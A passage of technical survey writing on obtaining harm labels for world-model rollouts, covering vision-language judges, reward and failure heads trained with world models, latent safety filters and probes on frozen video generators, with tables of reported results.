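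The false successes may occur partly because the judge knows what is supposed to happen. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed a judge that first describes 32 frames without seeing the instruction. It then compares its description with a fixed list of the task's requirements, looking again at disputed frames and using a motion tracker as additional evidence. A final rule, the failure gate, sets the reward to zero if the evidence establishes failure or if the essential part of the video cannot be assessed.

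They tested it on 80 difficult clips, 60 of which deserved no reward. The table shows how many of those 60 nevertheless received one, with two different vision-language models doing the judging:

| Method | Doubao 2.1 Pro | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring by the model | 50 | 57 |
| Full procedure without the failure gate | 48 | 51 |
| Full procedure without the instruction-free description | 6 | 6 |
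| Full procedure | 0 | 3 |

Two standard reward models for generated video, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex, gave a positive reward to all 60 clips. The gate used by Li and colleagues made the largest difference because it overrides their weighted sum of task completion, physical plausibility and image quality. Without it, a clip in which the robot fails completely but moves plausibly in clear images still receives 0.30 out of 1. A developer who combines harm with other qualities in a single score will have the same problem.

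These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the reference labels came from an automatic procedure rather than from people, and Li and colleagues had used the same clips while developing the judge. The default for unclear videos also needs to be reversed for harm labels. Withholding a reward when the important part of a video is hidden is cautious, but giving that video a harm score of zero would label it safe. Blur, shadows and foreground objects can all hide a contact, so an unclear clip should get no label or count as possibly harmful.

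### How four judges compare with people

Dai and colleagues measured single verdicts better, because they compared their judges with human labels. Three annotators from outside the team watched 280 generated videos and marked whether each contained a violation, meaning that the camera passed through an obstacle or the obstacle disappeared. A majority agreed on a yes-or-no answer for 269 videos, and 44 of those contained a violation. Four vision-language models judged the same videos.

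| Judge | Recall (share of violations found) | Precision (share of alarms that were right) | Agreement with the geometric evaluator (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Claude found about 40 of the 44 violations and raised about 11 false alarms. GPT-6 Astra missed more violations but was seldom wrong when it flagged one. The two open models missed more than 40% of the violations. The human annotators also disagreed with each other at times (kappa was between 0.78 and 0.80 for each pair), so a model that disagrees with the majority is not always clearly wrong.

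The precision figures apply only when violations are about as common as in this sample, where they made up 16% of the videos. Claude raised 11 false alarms on 225 harmless videos, a rate of about 5%. If a judge with the same error rates checked 1,000 driving rollouts, 10 of which contained a collision, it would find about 9 of the collisions and raise about 48 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be real. With GPT-6 Astra's lower false-alarm rate, nearly four in ten would be real. Where harm is rare, a developer should have a person or a second method check the alarms before using them as labels.

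The reported violation rate also varies considerably between judges. On 81 videos that the world model LingBot-World 2.0 generated from images with stationary obstacles, Claude reported violations in 72% and Qwen in 41%. On 50 videos with moving obstacles, the order reversed, with Qwen reporting violations in 34%, Claude in 22% and GPT-6 Astra in 14%. Moving obstacles are normal in traffic, so judges need to be checked separately against human labels on videos that contain them.

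All these numbers measure how well judges notice when a world model breaks a physical rule. Wang and colleagues' results on simulator images suggest that recognising a light touch between a robot and a person may be harder.

### Objects that vanish, melt or merge

In generated video, there may be no fact about whether a collision happened, whereas real footage records a definite event even if it is blurred or badly framed. NoPeBench distinguishes three cases: the camera enters a solid object, it jumps from one side of the object to the other between frames, or the obstacle disappears as the camera approaches. The user's command drives the camera into an obstacle on every route, and five of the six models produced one of these outcomes on 77% to 95% of routes. The sixth, WorldPlay2, did so on 11%, and on 36% its camera backed away from the obstacle.

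Robot videos fail in a similar way. Jeon and colleagues found that the generated scene is typically stable until the robot touches an object, which may then fall apart or change into an unrecognisable shape.

Suppose a generated car reaches a cyclist, the two shapes merge for a few frames, and the car drives on while the cyclist reappears behind it. A geometry program that tests for overlap will report a collision. A crash detector may find no impact, and a judge asked whether anyone was hurt may answer that the cyclist is still riding. Each answer fits some of the frames. People had trouble with such material too. Dai and colleagues had 280 videos annotated, and annotators could mark a video as unclear or corrupted instead of choosing one of the two answers. For 11 of the videos, neither answer got a majority.

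Discarding these rollouts distorts the remaining labels, because the video fails most often around contact. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rollouts lead to contact, and the video breaks down in 60 of those and in 18 of the other 900. After the developer discards the broken ones, 40 contacts remain among 922 rollouts, and the apparent collision rate falls from 10% to 4.3%. A harm reporter using this set would be trained on too few collisions, and mostly on the kinds that the world model draws well. Developers who discard rollouts should at least record how close the bodies were when the video failed.

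For stationary obstacles, it is better to derive the label from the frames before contact. A program can rebuild the scene from the last intact frames and move the vehicle's outline along the planned path, as the depth-based guard does with the camera. This gives a label even if the generator would later show the car passing through the wall. With moving road users, the program also has to assume where they will go. The dashcam benchmark of Goldshmidt and colleagues replays the road users' recorded paths and assumes that nobody reacts, which is reasonable for a few seconds at most.

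### What a perfect reader would recover

Better depth networks and stronger judges will make fewer errors in reading the video, but they can still label only what it shows. When LingBot-World 2.0 erases a wall and moves the camera through the empty space, the correct description of the video is that nothing was in the way. Dai and colleagues can count this as a violation because they have Unreal Engine's map and the earlier frames, both of which show the wall. Someone who sees only the later frames has no reason to suspect a collision.

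When a wall vanishes from a generated video, the earlier frames still show it, so a tool, judge or person labeling the video has evidence of the error. But a generated car that brakes harder than a wet road would allow may look right in every frame, leaving no visible defect to find.

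## Reward, cost and failure heads trained together with the world model

A developer who can retrain the world model can add a head, a small output network that takes the latent state at each step and predicts a reward, a cost, a contact or the end of the episode. The head learns from recordings that include labels as well as video and actions. After training, it produces a label for every step of every rollout, so the developer does not have to infer labels from the generated frames.

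### The joint loss

Training minimises a single sum:

total loss = prediction loss + w · Σ error(h(z(t)), y(t))

The prediction loss measures how far the generated frames, or their compressed codes, are from the recorded ones. In the second term, z(t) is the latent state at step t, h is the head, y(t) is the recorded label, and w is the weight on the term. Training adjusts both the world model and the head to reduce this term, so the latent state has to keep the information that separates harmful steps from harmless ones.

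In the earlier example, braking at 8 m/s² hits the cyclist and braking at 9 m/s² does not, but the videos look almost the same, so the prediction loss barely penalizes the model for giving both the same latent states. If any contact counts as harm, the labels are 1 and 0, and the second term does penalize this.

The joint loss extends existing labels y(t) to new rollouts, but those labels still have to come from a physics simulator's privileged state, a game's event log, an extra sensor or a person who watched the recording.

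### Dreamer's reward and continuation heads

These heads come from reinforcement learning, where a policy training on imagined steps needs a reward for each one. Dreamer, a series of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and others, trains its policy on rollouts from a learned world model. A reward head scores each step, and a continuation head predicts whether the episode goes on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, shows how the textbook's sample code uses the end of an episode: it sets the discount on later rewards to zero. In simplified form, the return from step t is

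R(t) = r(t) + γ · c(t) · R(t+1),

where r is the predicted reward, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends.

Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point per step, γ is 0.997, and a fall ends the episode. A robot that never falls has a return of about 333, while one that falls on the current step gets 1. The continuation head therefore works as a harm label, provided that only harm ends an episode. If finishing the task also ends it, c = 0 can mean either a fall or a success.

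Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained the latest version, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of recorded play in the video game Minecraft (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). They first trained the video model alone. Next they added heads for actions and rewards and continued training with both the video model's loss and the heads' loss, taking the rewards for 20 tasks from game events logged in the recordings. Finally they froze the video model and improved the policy on its rollouts, which the reward head scored. The agent obtained a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games and an iron pickaxe in 29%, without practising in the game itself.

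Hafner and colleagues drew half of the training clips from moments when a player completed a task, to give the reward head enough positive examples. They left these clips out of the video-prediction loss "to avoid optimistic generations", since a model trained on too many successes would generate successes too often. A developer who oversamples crashes to train a harm head could likewise leave them out of the video-prediction loss, since the model might otherwise generate too many crashes.

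### World-VLA-Loop's reward head

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, attached a reward head to Cosmos-Predict 2, an NVIDIA video model that generates robot video from a few starting frames and a sequence of arm movements. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages to produce the latent codes of a video. The head maps these latent codes to one reward per time step. During training, the head's squared error against the recorded rewards is added to the usual diffusion loss, with a weight that depends on how much noise remains.

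The recorded rewards mark each step as a success or not. Liu and colleagues pretrained the model on 35,000 labelled trajectories from the ManiSkill simulator, then fine-tuned it on about 100 trajectories per task, including many near-successes, for tasks in the LIBERO simulator and on a real robot arm. When the trained model generates a rollout, a predicted reward above 0.9 counts as success.

They argue that this is better than showing the video to an outside judge. The head reads the same latents that produce the frames, so its rewards should match what the frames show. It needs no separate reward model, and the reward loss should also teach the generator to separate success from failure. They tested these claims by replaying recorded actions in the world model and comparing the results with what had really happened:

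| Share of rollouts with the correct outcome | LIBERO task 1 | LIBERO task 2 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated video, model trained without the head | 68% | 70% | 80% |
| Generated video, model trained with the head | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Label from the reward head | 88% | 90% | 94% |
| Label from Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model | 84% | 58% | 84% |

Removing the head lowered the video's accuracy by 24, 20 and 10 percentage points. Across eight tasks with 50 rollouts each, the full model's video showed the correct outcome 88.5% of the time, and the head gave the correct label 87.25% of the time.

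Scoring both labellers against the real outcome rather than the video makes the comparison with Qwen less conclusive, because a judge that correctly describes a wrong video is marked wrong. On the second LIBERO task, this can explain at most 5 of Qwen's 21 errors, since the video was wrong in only 5 of the 50 rollouts. Qwen must have misread at least 16 videos that showed the correct outcome. But Qwen3-VL-8B is a small model, and Dai and colleagues found large differences between judges, so a stronger judge might make the difference between the two labellers much smaller.

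Liu and colleagues then used the head's rewards to train OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Its success rate on six LIBERO tasks rose by an average of 12.7 points, to between 91.9% and 100%. On the real arm, it placed a cup correctly in 11 of 30 attempts, up from 4, and pushed a cube into a dustpan in 12 of 30, up from 8. After a second round, with the world model retrained on the improved policy's attempts, the counts rose to 15 and 16.

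In a repeat of the training on two LIBERO tasks, a vision-language model supplied the rewards. The policy reached 93.9% and 88.0%, compared with 97.9% and 91.9% with the head. A policy can evidently learn almost as much from a separate model's rewards, even though individual labels may be less accurate.

The rewards above measure only success, so a harm head would need different labels. A robot that misses the cup and one that crushes it both receive a reward of 0.

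### Latent safety filters

The latent safety filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) predicts harm directly. It is designed for harms that are easy to recognise but hard to define with distances, such as spilling the contents of a bag. Its head is a failure classifier that gives each latent state z a margin m(z), which is positive for safe states and negative for failures. Developers can train the classifier jointly with the world model or add it afterwards.

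The classifier labels only the current moment, and a robot needs a warning before the spill. The filter therefore computes a second quantity over imagined futures:

V(z) = min{ m(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

V is the worst margin the robot will encounter even if it always takes the safest available action. For the car travelling at 10 m/s with the cyclist 6.00 m ahead, the margin m is the gap in metres. If the brakes can manage at most 8 m/s², the car needs 6.25 m to stop. In that case m is still 6.00, but V is −0.25 because no available action can prevent a collision. With brakes that can manage 9 m/s², V is 0.44. When a proposed action would lead to a V below a small threshold, the filter replaces it with the safest action. V thus gives the kind of label a harm reporter needs, one that applies to an action before its harm occurs.

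Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on three tasks. The first was a simulated car with an obstacle, which was simple enough that they could calculate the correct answer for every state. They labelled the training images using the simulator's privileged state. The filter, working from images and the car's heading, scored 0.984 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and a version that read the true state scored 0.987. The image-based filter avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting points where one was avoidable, and the other version did so from 246.

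In the second task, a simulated arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. Touching and tilting were allowed, so a contact flag would have been the wrong label. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, and the classifier flagged the failure at step 28, after they had fallen. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share in which a block toppled from 36% to 20% and raised safe successes from 64% to 80%.

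In the third task, a real robot arm lifted an open bag of Skittles. No simulator could supply labels, so the researchers marked spills by hand in 1,300 recorded trajectories, including 150 demonstrations with spills. A poorly trained policy spilled in 11 of 15 lifts on its own and in 4 of 15 with the filter. In three of those four spills, only one Skittle fell.

The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised these as similar bags, while the world model predicted that they would move like the ones in its training data. If so, the robot could spill the sweets even if the classifier labelled every imagined state correctly.

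In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a car that never entered a forbidden area. When they steered the imagined car into that area, the model generated a car that jumped back to a safe place, so there was no failure for the safety filter to detect.

Their solution treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. Several small networks each predict the next latent state, and their disagreement u indicates how far the situation is from the training data. The new margin is the smaller of m(z) and κ(ε − u), where κ is a scaling constant and ε is a threshold set using familiar recordings that the researchers held back from training. Any step with u above ε then counts as unsafe, whatever the classifier says. On a simulated task of pulling out the middle block of a stack, over 1,000 trials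 per method, the results were:

| Method | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Filter with the uncertainty term | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The new filter intervened more often, in about 38% of steps compared with 7%. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even in familiar situations, where the networks may all agree.

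A correct world model can also miss harm by chance, because each rollout shows only one possible future. If an action causes a spill one time in ten, a single rollout will usually show no spill, and the action will be labelled "safe". In *STRESSDREAM*, Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) steered a video model towards plausible failures by adjusting the random noise it starts from. This raised the share of failures they detected from 54% to 94%.

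### What agreement between label and video shows

A head and a video decoder that read the same latent state tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that a car brakes as hard on a wet road as on a dry one. The video may then show the car stopping short of a cyclist, and the head may predict no harm, when a real car would have hit the cyclist.

Even labels that matched the video perfectly would only be as accurate as the video. If the video shows the correct outcome in 90% of rollouts and the label matches the video in 98%, the label is correct in between 88% and 92%. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a related bound on the error in a policy's predicted return. The bound adds one term for the reward model and another for the world model's dynamics, so a perfect reward head removes only the first. *When World Models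 Lie* (2026) raises a similar concern about safety filters, where an optimistic world model predicts harmless results for unsafe actions and so delays the filter's intervention.

The head and the video are less closely tied than Liu and colleagues suggest. They call the two "highly consistent" but report only the accuracy of each, so the two could agree on anywhere from 76% to 97% of rollouts. In the cup task, the head gave the correct label in 47 of 50 rollouts and the video showed the correct outcome in 45, so the head was right in at least two rollouts where the video was wrong. In the cube task, the video was right in at least three rollouts that the head mislabelled. A head trained on real outcomes can evidently use information that does not appear in the frames, which is an advantage if the label is meant to describe the real outcome.

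### Heads trained on true histories

During training, a head mostly receives latent states that the world model computed from recorded frames. In a rollout it receives predicted states instead, and these drift away from anything in the recordings. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves that a reward model accurate at every step can still become inaccurate over a long rollout because its inputs drift.

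Developers limit this drift by keeping rollouts short. In the car task, Nakamura and colleagues started each rollout from a recorded observation and stopped it after 25 steps. For most LIBERO tasks, Liu and colleagues generated around 220 frames in about ten chunks, and the head's labels were still mostly correct. They left out tasks of more than 300 frames because the video became too blurred. *Dream to Remember* (2026) uses success classifiers on the latent states of one world model, but trains none for a second world model, which was considered too inaccurate for improving a policy.

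A policy's high score doesn't show that the imagined states are accurate. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports that two widely used agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, can earn high rewards even though their latent rollouts become inaccurate within a few steps.

Another remedy is to train the head on imagined states. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) defines hallucinated reward error as the difference between the reward predicted for an imagined state and the reward the real environment gives at the same step, when the world model and the environment receive the same actions. In its experiments, planning with a flawed world model failed catastrophically even when the reward function was perfect, and training to reduce the hallucinated error improved performance significantly.

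In the wet-road example, this method would pair the imagined car that stops 0.44 m short with the recorded collision. The head could then learn that an imagined stop this close means a real crash, and it would correctly label the stop as a crash even though the video shows none. This works only where someone has recorded the real result of the action. The latent state must also distinguish wet roads from dry ones, or the head would start labelling safe stops on dry roads as crashes.

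### Harm that the input does not show

A loss cannot add information to the latent state if the sensors never captured it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax passed 72°C. An infrared camera supplied the labels. A filter given infrared and colour images lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, but one given only colour images failed in 17.

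A simple classifier on the colour images was right 87% of the time, mainly because most moments were safe. When Kim and colleagues weighted the safe and unsafe classes equally, its accuracy was 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

In a second task, the robot tipped an opaque bottle that might contain rice. Colour images showed a spill clearly once it had begun, but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model without touch sensing put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also received touch data made this mistake only once. A model can therefore score well at recognising harm in recorded frames but still predict the same harm poorly.

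### Whether labels should shape the world model

The evidence that joint training improves the world model is mixed. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, built their own version of Dreamer 4 and continued its training with and without a reward head. Across 200 simulated tasks, they found no significant difference in prediction quality. Their main measure was the similarity of generated and recorded images, which may barely change when a gripper misses a cup by a few millimetres. Liu and colleagues measured whether the task ended correctly, and fine-tuned on recordings chosen to make success and failure hard to tell apart. A reward head may therefore help in such cases without improving the video in general.

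In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) compared three places to use the safety labels: in a classifier on a frozen world model, in the world model's joint loss, and in a separate encoder that processes the camera images alongside an unchanged world model. They grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and counted the safe examples that shared a cell with a dangerous one. If 30 of 100 safe examples share a cell with a dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 30 to block every dangerous example in the data.

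In a simulated navigation task, the separate encoder kept safe and dangerous examples most distinct. The filter using it refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals when all three filters were calibrated to the same limit on accepting dangerous actions. This result favours keeping the label network separate from the generator, at least for judging an action from the current camera image. To label a later step of a rollout, the separate encoder would have to use generated frames, so its labels would depend on the outcome those frames show, as they would for any other model that labels from the video.

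## State decoders attached to a frozen generator

A developer who has a world model's weights but does not want to retrain it can freeze the model and train a separate state decoder on its internal activations. This works with open models such as Wan 2.1, but not with Genie 4, whose users receive only the finished video.

### Fitting a probe

The simplest state decoder is a linear probe, which estimates a physical quantity as a weighted sum of activations. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, fitted probes to three open video models: Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They worked as follows:

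1. They rendered 200 videos of each of three scenes in the Genesis physics simulator: a rolling ball, colliding balls and a ball in flight. The simulator supplied the true values of quantities such as speed, momentum and gravity.
2. They compressed each video with the video model's own encoder and added noise, since these models generate video by removing noise.
3. They ran the frozen model once on the noisy video and recorded the activations of one layer. Averaging the activations for the part of the picture around the ball gave a vector h.
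4. They used ridge regression to find the weights w and constant b that minimise Σ(y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖², where y is the simulator's value. The λ term keeps the weights small, because a probe with thousands of inputs could otherwise fit 200 videos perfectly and fail on the next one.
5. They scored the probe on videos that they had left out of the fit.

The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The median R² was about 0.98 for Wan and CogVideoX, and 0.84 for Open-Sora.

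Step 1 reintroduces privileged state during training. Step 3 also used the ball's position from the simulator, whereas a generated video would need a tracker to find it. The open question for labelling is whether the probe still works on scenes that no simulator produced.

Kneifl and colleagues tested a milder version of this by changing the floor, replacing the ball with a drinks can, moving the camera or adding more balls. They kept the weights w but refitted the output's scale and offset on ten labelled videos from each new scene. After refitting, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora. A decoder that scores well on familiar scenes therefore may not transfer to new ones.

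The refitting matters for harm labels. Suppose that in a new scene a probe for the gap between two bodies gives 0.8 times the true gap plus 0.30 m. The probe still ranks near misses correctly, but its output at the moment of contact is 0.30 m, so a program that registers a collision only when the output reaches zero will miss it. A generated video does not come with ten labelled examples for correcting this error.

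### The NoPeWorld head

Dai and colleagues built a decoder that predicts contact directly while the world model is generating video. Their method, NoPeWorld, adds a head with fewer than two million parameters to a frozen model. They tested it on six world models, each with at least 8.6 billion parameters, and trained a separate head for each.

For the next chunk of video, the head evaluates 34 candidate movements: the user's command, a stop, shortened versions of the command, and turns to either side. It adds an encoding of each movement to the activations for every patch of the picture, then uses attention to give more weight to the patches that matter for that movement. It outputs a probability that the movement is safe, the clearance in metres, and a score for how well the movement matches what the user wanted.

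The labels come from 729 videos of 44 scenes in Unreal Engine. Dai and colleagues moved a disc with a radius of 0.25 m along each candidate movement on the engine's map of solid objects and recorded its smallest clearance d, which is negative if the disc enters an object. The training target for safety is

P = Φ((d − 0.05 m) / 0.03 m),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A clearance of 0.12 m gives 0.99, one of 0.05 m gives 0.50, and bare contact gives 0.05. Movements that are nearly too close to call thus get intermediate labels. In effect, the head is a learned substitute for the rule that a physics simulator applies to its stored state.

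The world models generate video in chunks of about 0.7 to 1.5 seconds. In prediction mode, the head reads activations from the previous chunk before the model starts generating the next one. In collision mode, it reads the first denoising step of the new chunk, when the frames are still almost pure noise. If the probability of safety is below a threshold, the system replaces the command with the safe movement closest to the user's intention.

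Dai and colleagues first replayed the engine's true frames on 100 routes that lead into obstacles and counted the head's wrong decisions. They then let the world models generate the video on the same routes, with and without the head. The table shows the results for collision mode:

| World model | Unsafe commands missed | Safe commands changed | Routes with a violation, without head | Routes with a violation, with head |
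|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 2.6% | 7.0% | 89% | 7% |
| HY-WorldPlay | 4.0% | 9.2% | 86% | 15% |
| Echo-WM | 3.3% | 19.2% | 86% | 3% |
| Evoke-Turbo | 11.5% | 4.4% | 77% | 30% |
| WorldPlay2 | 0.6% | 14.6% | 11% | 1% |
| Hy-Nomas | 1.5% | 49.4% | 95% | 40% |

The camera passed through an obstacle or the obstacle vanished on an average of 16% of routes, down from 74%. Prediction mode, which five of the models support, missed 1.4% to 6.6% of unsafe commands.

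The head changed half of the safe commands on Hy-Nomas, so a harm reporter trained on those decisions would learn to flag many harmless movements as dangerous. Some of these changes result from the thresholds, which set the minimum probability of safety between 0.80 and 0.95. A trainer could instead use the probabilities as graded labels.

Hy-Nomas also shows that a correct decision about a command does not guarantee a correct video. The head missed 1.5% of unsafe commands on true frames, but 40% of the generated videos contained a violation. Without the head, 22% of this model's videos contained a violation even on routes with nothing in the way, which suggests that the generator often departs from the commanded path.

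### A contact that the video does not show

Without intervention, LingBot-World 2.0 moved the camera through an obstacle or erased the obstacle on 89% of the routes. On the same routes, a head using the model's activations missed only 2.6% of the commands that would have caused contact. The hidden states therefore contained enough information to predict collisions that the generated frames did not show.

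Dai and colleagues showed that the head was not reading later frames. They replaced all the true frames after a chosen moment with frames from a different route, and every decision up to that moment stayed the same.

They conclude that the generator "knows, and does not act on what it knows". It is also possible that the activations represent only where the wall is, and that the head learned from the engine's labels that moving into a wall causes contact. When the head evaluates a movement towards a wall, its attention falls mainly on the blocking surface, which is consistent with both explanations. Stating the rule in the prompt did not help the generators much. When the prompt gave the obstacle's position and said that the camera must stop or slide along it, the average violation rate was still about 75%.

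Either way, this kind of decoder can label the command correctly even when the video is wrong, because it assigns the label before the wall disappears and has learned from the engine what should happen next.

That advantage lasts only until the generator erases the wall and adds the empty frames to its history. A trainer should therefore use the decoder's answer from before contact, as with labels read from the frames.

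Dai and colleagues tested no real collisions, so "right" in these tests also means that the label matched Unreal Engine. The head's labels cover contact with solid objects at camera height, and the 100 routes exclude glass, thin poles and moving bodies. The head does not estimate how severe an impact is.

The head is also reliable only a short time ahead. On LingBot-World 2.0, its AUC for recognising an unsafe command was about 0.96 for the current chunk, 0.83 one chunk (0.75 s) ahead and 0.64 to 0.67 two chunks ahead. At two chunks, a simple lookup based on the chunk's position in the video did better, scoring 0.69. A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) covers 15 m in 0.75 s but needs 22 m to stop even when braking at 9 m/s², so a warning one chunk ahead can come too late for the car to stop. To label an earlier decision, the trainer would have to run the rollout forward until the danger is close and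 assign the resulting label to the earlier action.

### Hidden states compared with frames

To find out whether the hidden states were necessary, Dai and colleagues trained the same kind of head on other inputs. One version received the compressed codes of the preceding chunk, and another received its decoded pixels. All scores are for LingBot-World 2.0 on eight held-out scenes:

| What the head reads | AUC for unsafe commands |
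|---|---|
| Hidden states, first step of the current chunk | 0.968 |
| Hidden states, previous chunk | 0.969 |
| Compressed codes, previous chunk | 0.847 |
| Pixels, previous chunk | 0.583 |
| Only the chunk's position in the video | 0.79 |

The pixel version did worse than a rule that ignores the picture. The training is probably more to blame than the pixels, because the depth-based guard also works from decoded frames and left violations on only 10% of routes on average, compared with 16% for the head in collision mode.

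The head can steer the camera along a wall, whereas the guard can only stop it. The head is also faster. In prediction mode it adds 0.7 s to a route that takes 53.7 s to generate, while the guard adds 14.7 s. The hidden states seem to represent the geometry in a form that a small head can learn to use from 729 videos, but the comparison does not show that the frames lack this geometry.

A diffusion model repeatedly computes an estimate of the finished output from its activations and its noisy input. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) makes the general point that if a probe on the activations beats a simple reading of that estimate, the information may merely be easier to extract from the activations. The fair test is to train equally flexible decoders on both and measure how much the activations add.

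Ghorbani ran this test on models that generate human movement as joint positions, from which a program can calculate balance, flight and falling speed exactly. With equally careful tuning, adding a layer's activations to the estimate improved the scores for balance and flight by at most 0.01, although the activations had at first appeared to contain more about the final movement than the estimate did. The activations helped more with the speed at which a jumping body falls, raising R² from 0.35 to 0.43 on one model 20% of the way through denoising, but the gain was below 0.02 by 60% of the way.

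These results concern the physics of the generated movement, which is the depicted outcome, so they do not contradict Dai and colleagues' finding that a decoder trained on the engine's outcome can disagree with the video. But they mean that a developer should try a model well trained to read the early frames before concluding that the hidden states are necessary.

The same argument limits what Kneifl and colleagues can conclude from their gravity results. Their probe, applied at a single frame's position in the sequence, recovered gravity with an R² of 0.41 to 0.81 from the model's activations, but only 0.07 to 0.12 from the compressed video. They infer that the model adds information missing from its input. But the model computes its activations from the compressed video, the first frame and added noise, so it can only make information about the clip's gravity that is already in those inputs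 easier to read.

### Transfer beyond the training scenes

Dai and colleagues trained their heads only on first-person movement through static Unreal scenes. They tested the heads, without retraining, on videos that the world models generated from 131 other images, 50 of which contained moving obstacles. Some of the test scenes had a third-person view. Collision mode reduced the average violation rate across the six models from 44% to 19% with static obstacles and from 22% to 8% with moving ones.

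This is the best evidence so far that a decoder trained on privileged state can work outside its simulator, but it is indirect. The images have no true map, so missed and false labels cannot be counted. Instead, vision-language judges decided whether each video contained a violation, and a head that stopped the camera too often would also lower the violation rate. In separate tests on unobstructed Unreal routes, the camera stopped early or retreated in at most 8% of videos, but Dai and colleagues did not run such a test on the open-domain images.

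A developer could measure the label errors directly by driving a robot or car slowly towards soft obstacles, logging contacts with a bumper sensor, and running the video through the frozen model. This would test transfer to real images without a serious accident.

### Probes for physical plausibility

Other researchers have trained probes to classify whole videos as physically plausible or implausible. These classifications are not harm labels, since a realistic crash is plausible and a cup passing harmlessly through a table is implausible. A reliable plausibility probe could still help by flagging rollouts whose depicted outcome should not be trusted.

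Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, used two benchmarks that pair possible events with impossible ones, such as an object disappearing. To obtain activations for an existing video, they ran the generator's sampling process backwards, from the finished video to noise. They then trained a linear probe on each layer's activations from this process to tell possible events from impossible ones. The probes on a small Wan model were about 81% accurate. Accuracy was about 71% for probes on V-JEPA 2, a network trained to predict missing parts of videos, and 50%, or chance, for probes on the compressed codes that the generators take as input.

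Esmati and colleagues concluded that the generator constructs the signal itself. Ghorbani repeated the test on Wan's compressed codes and also found nothing with a linear probe. But when he first calculated how much each region changed from one frame to the next, a linear probe picked the possible video from a matched pair almost 80% of the time. The signal was therefore present in the input, though the generator's activations may still be much easier to use, since the probe classified single videos correctly only 62% of the time.

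How a developer obtains the activations also affects the probe's accuracy. Esmati and colleagues' probe was 82% accurate with 100 backward steps but only 57% accurate with 20, even though the reconstructed video still looked faithful. A world model that generates its own rollout passes through these states directly, so a developer can record them without backward steps. A probe fitted on approximate states might need recalibration for the recorded ones.

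Labels can come from human raters as well as from simulators and staged benchmarks. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) used about 4,500 generated videos that people had rated for physical common sense. They passed noisy versions of these videos through frozen generators and trained a small verifier on the activations. Its AUC was at most 0.68. In a related test with linear probes, the average AUC was 0.611 when the training and test videos came from the same generator and 0.538 when they came from different ones, evidently because the probes had learned a good deal about each generator's style.

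An AUC of 0.68 is far too low for labelling individual rollouts, but a verifier with that score can help choose between them. Tang and colleagues started generating four videos at once and used the verifier to drop the less promising ones partway through. On one model, this matched the physical consistency achieved by finishing all four and picking the best, and took 37% less time.

### Decoding a quantity without being able to change it

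A probe may be able to read the gap between a car and a cyclist even if the generator doesn't use that gap to draw the next frame. To test whether a generator uses what a probe reads, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, edited that information and checked whether the output changed to match. They trained transformers of the same design on two kinds of small world with a known state.

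One was the board game Othello, in which the model receives a sequence of moves and predicts the next legal one. The state is the board, and an edit flips the colour of one token, which should change which moves are legal. The other, called Rayworld, has two discs moving at constant velocity in a plane. The model receives a one-dimensional picture of them made by casting rays. The state is the discs' positions and velocities, and an edit moves one disc.

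A linear probe f(z) = Wz + b decodes the state from the activations z. To change the state to a target s*, the researchers modified the activations as follows:

z* = z + α · W⁺(s* − f(z)).

W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. With α = 1, this is the smallest change that makes the probe output exactly s*. They also trained an inverse map M, a small network that computes activations directly from the state, z* = M(s*). Its output replaces the activations at one layer.

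Each edit's score ranges from −1, if the relevant part of the prediction still matched the original world, to +1, if it matched the edited one. The decoding score works like R², where 1 is a perfect score.

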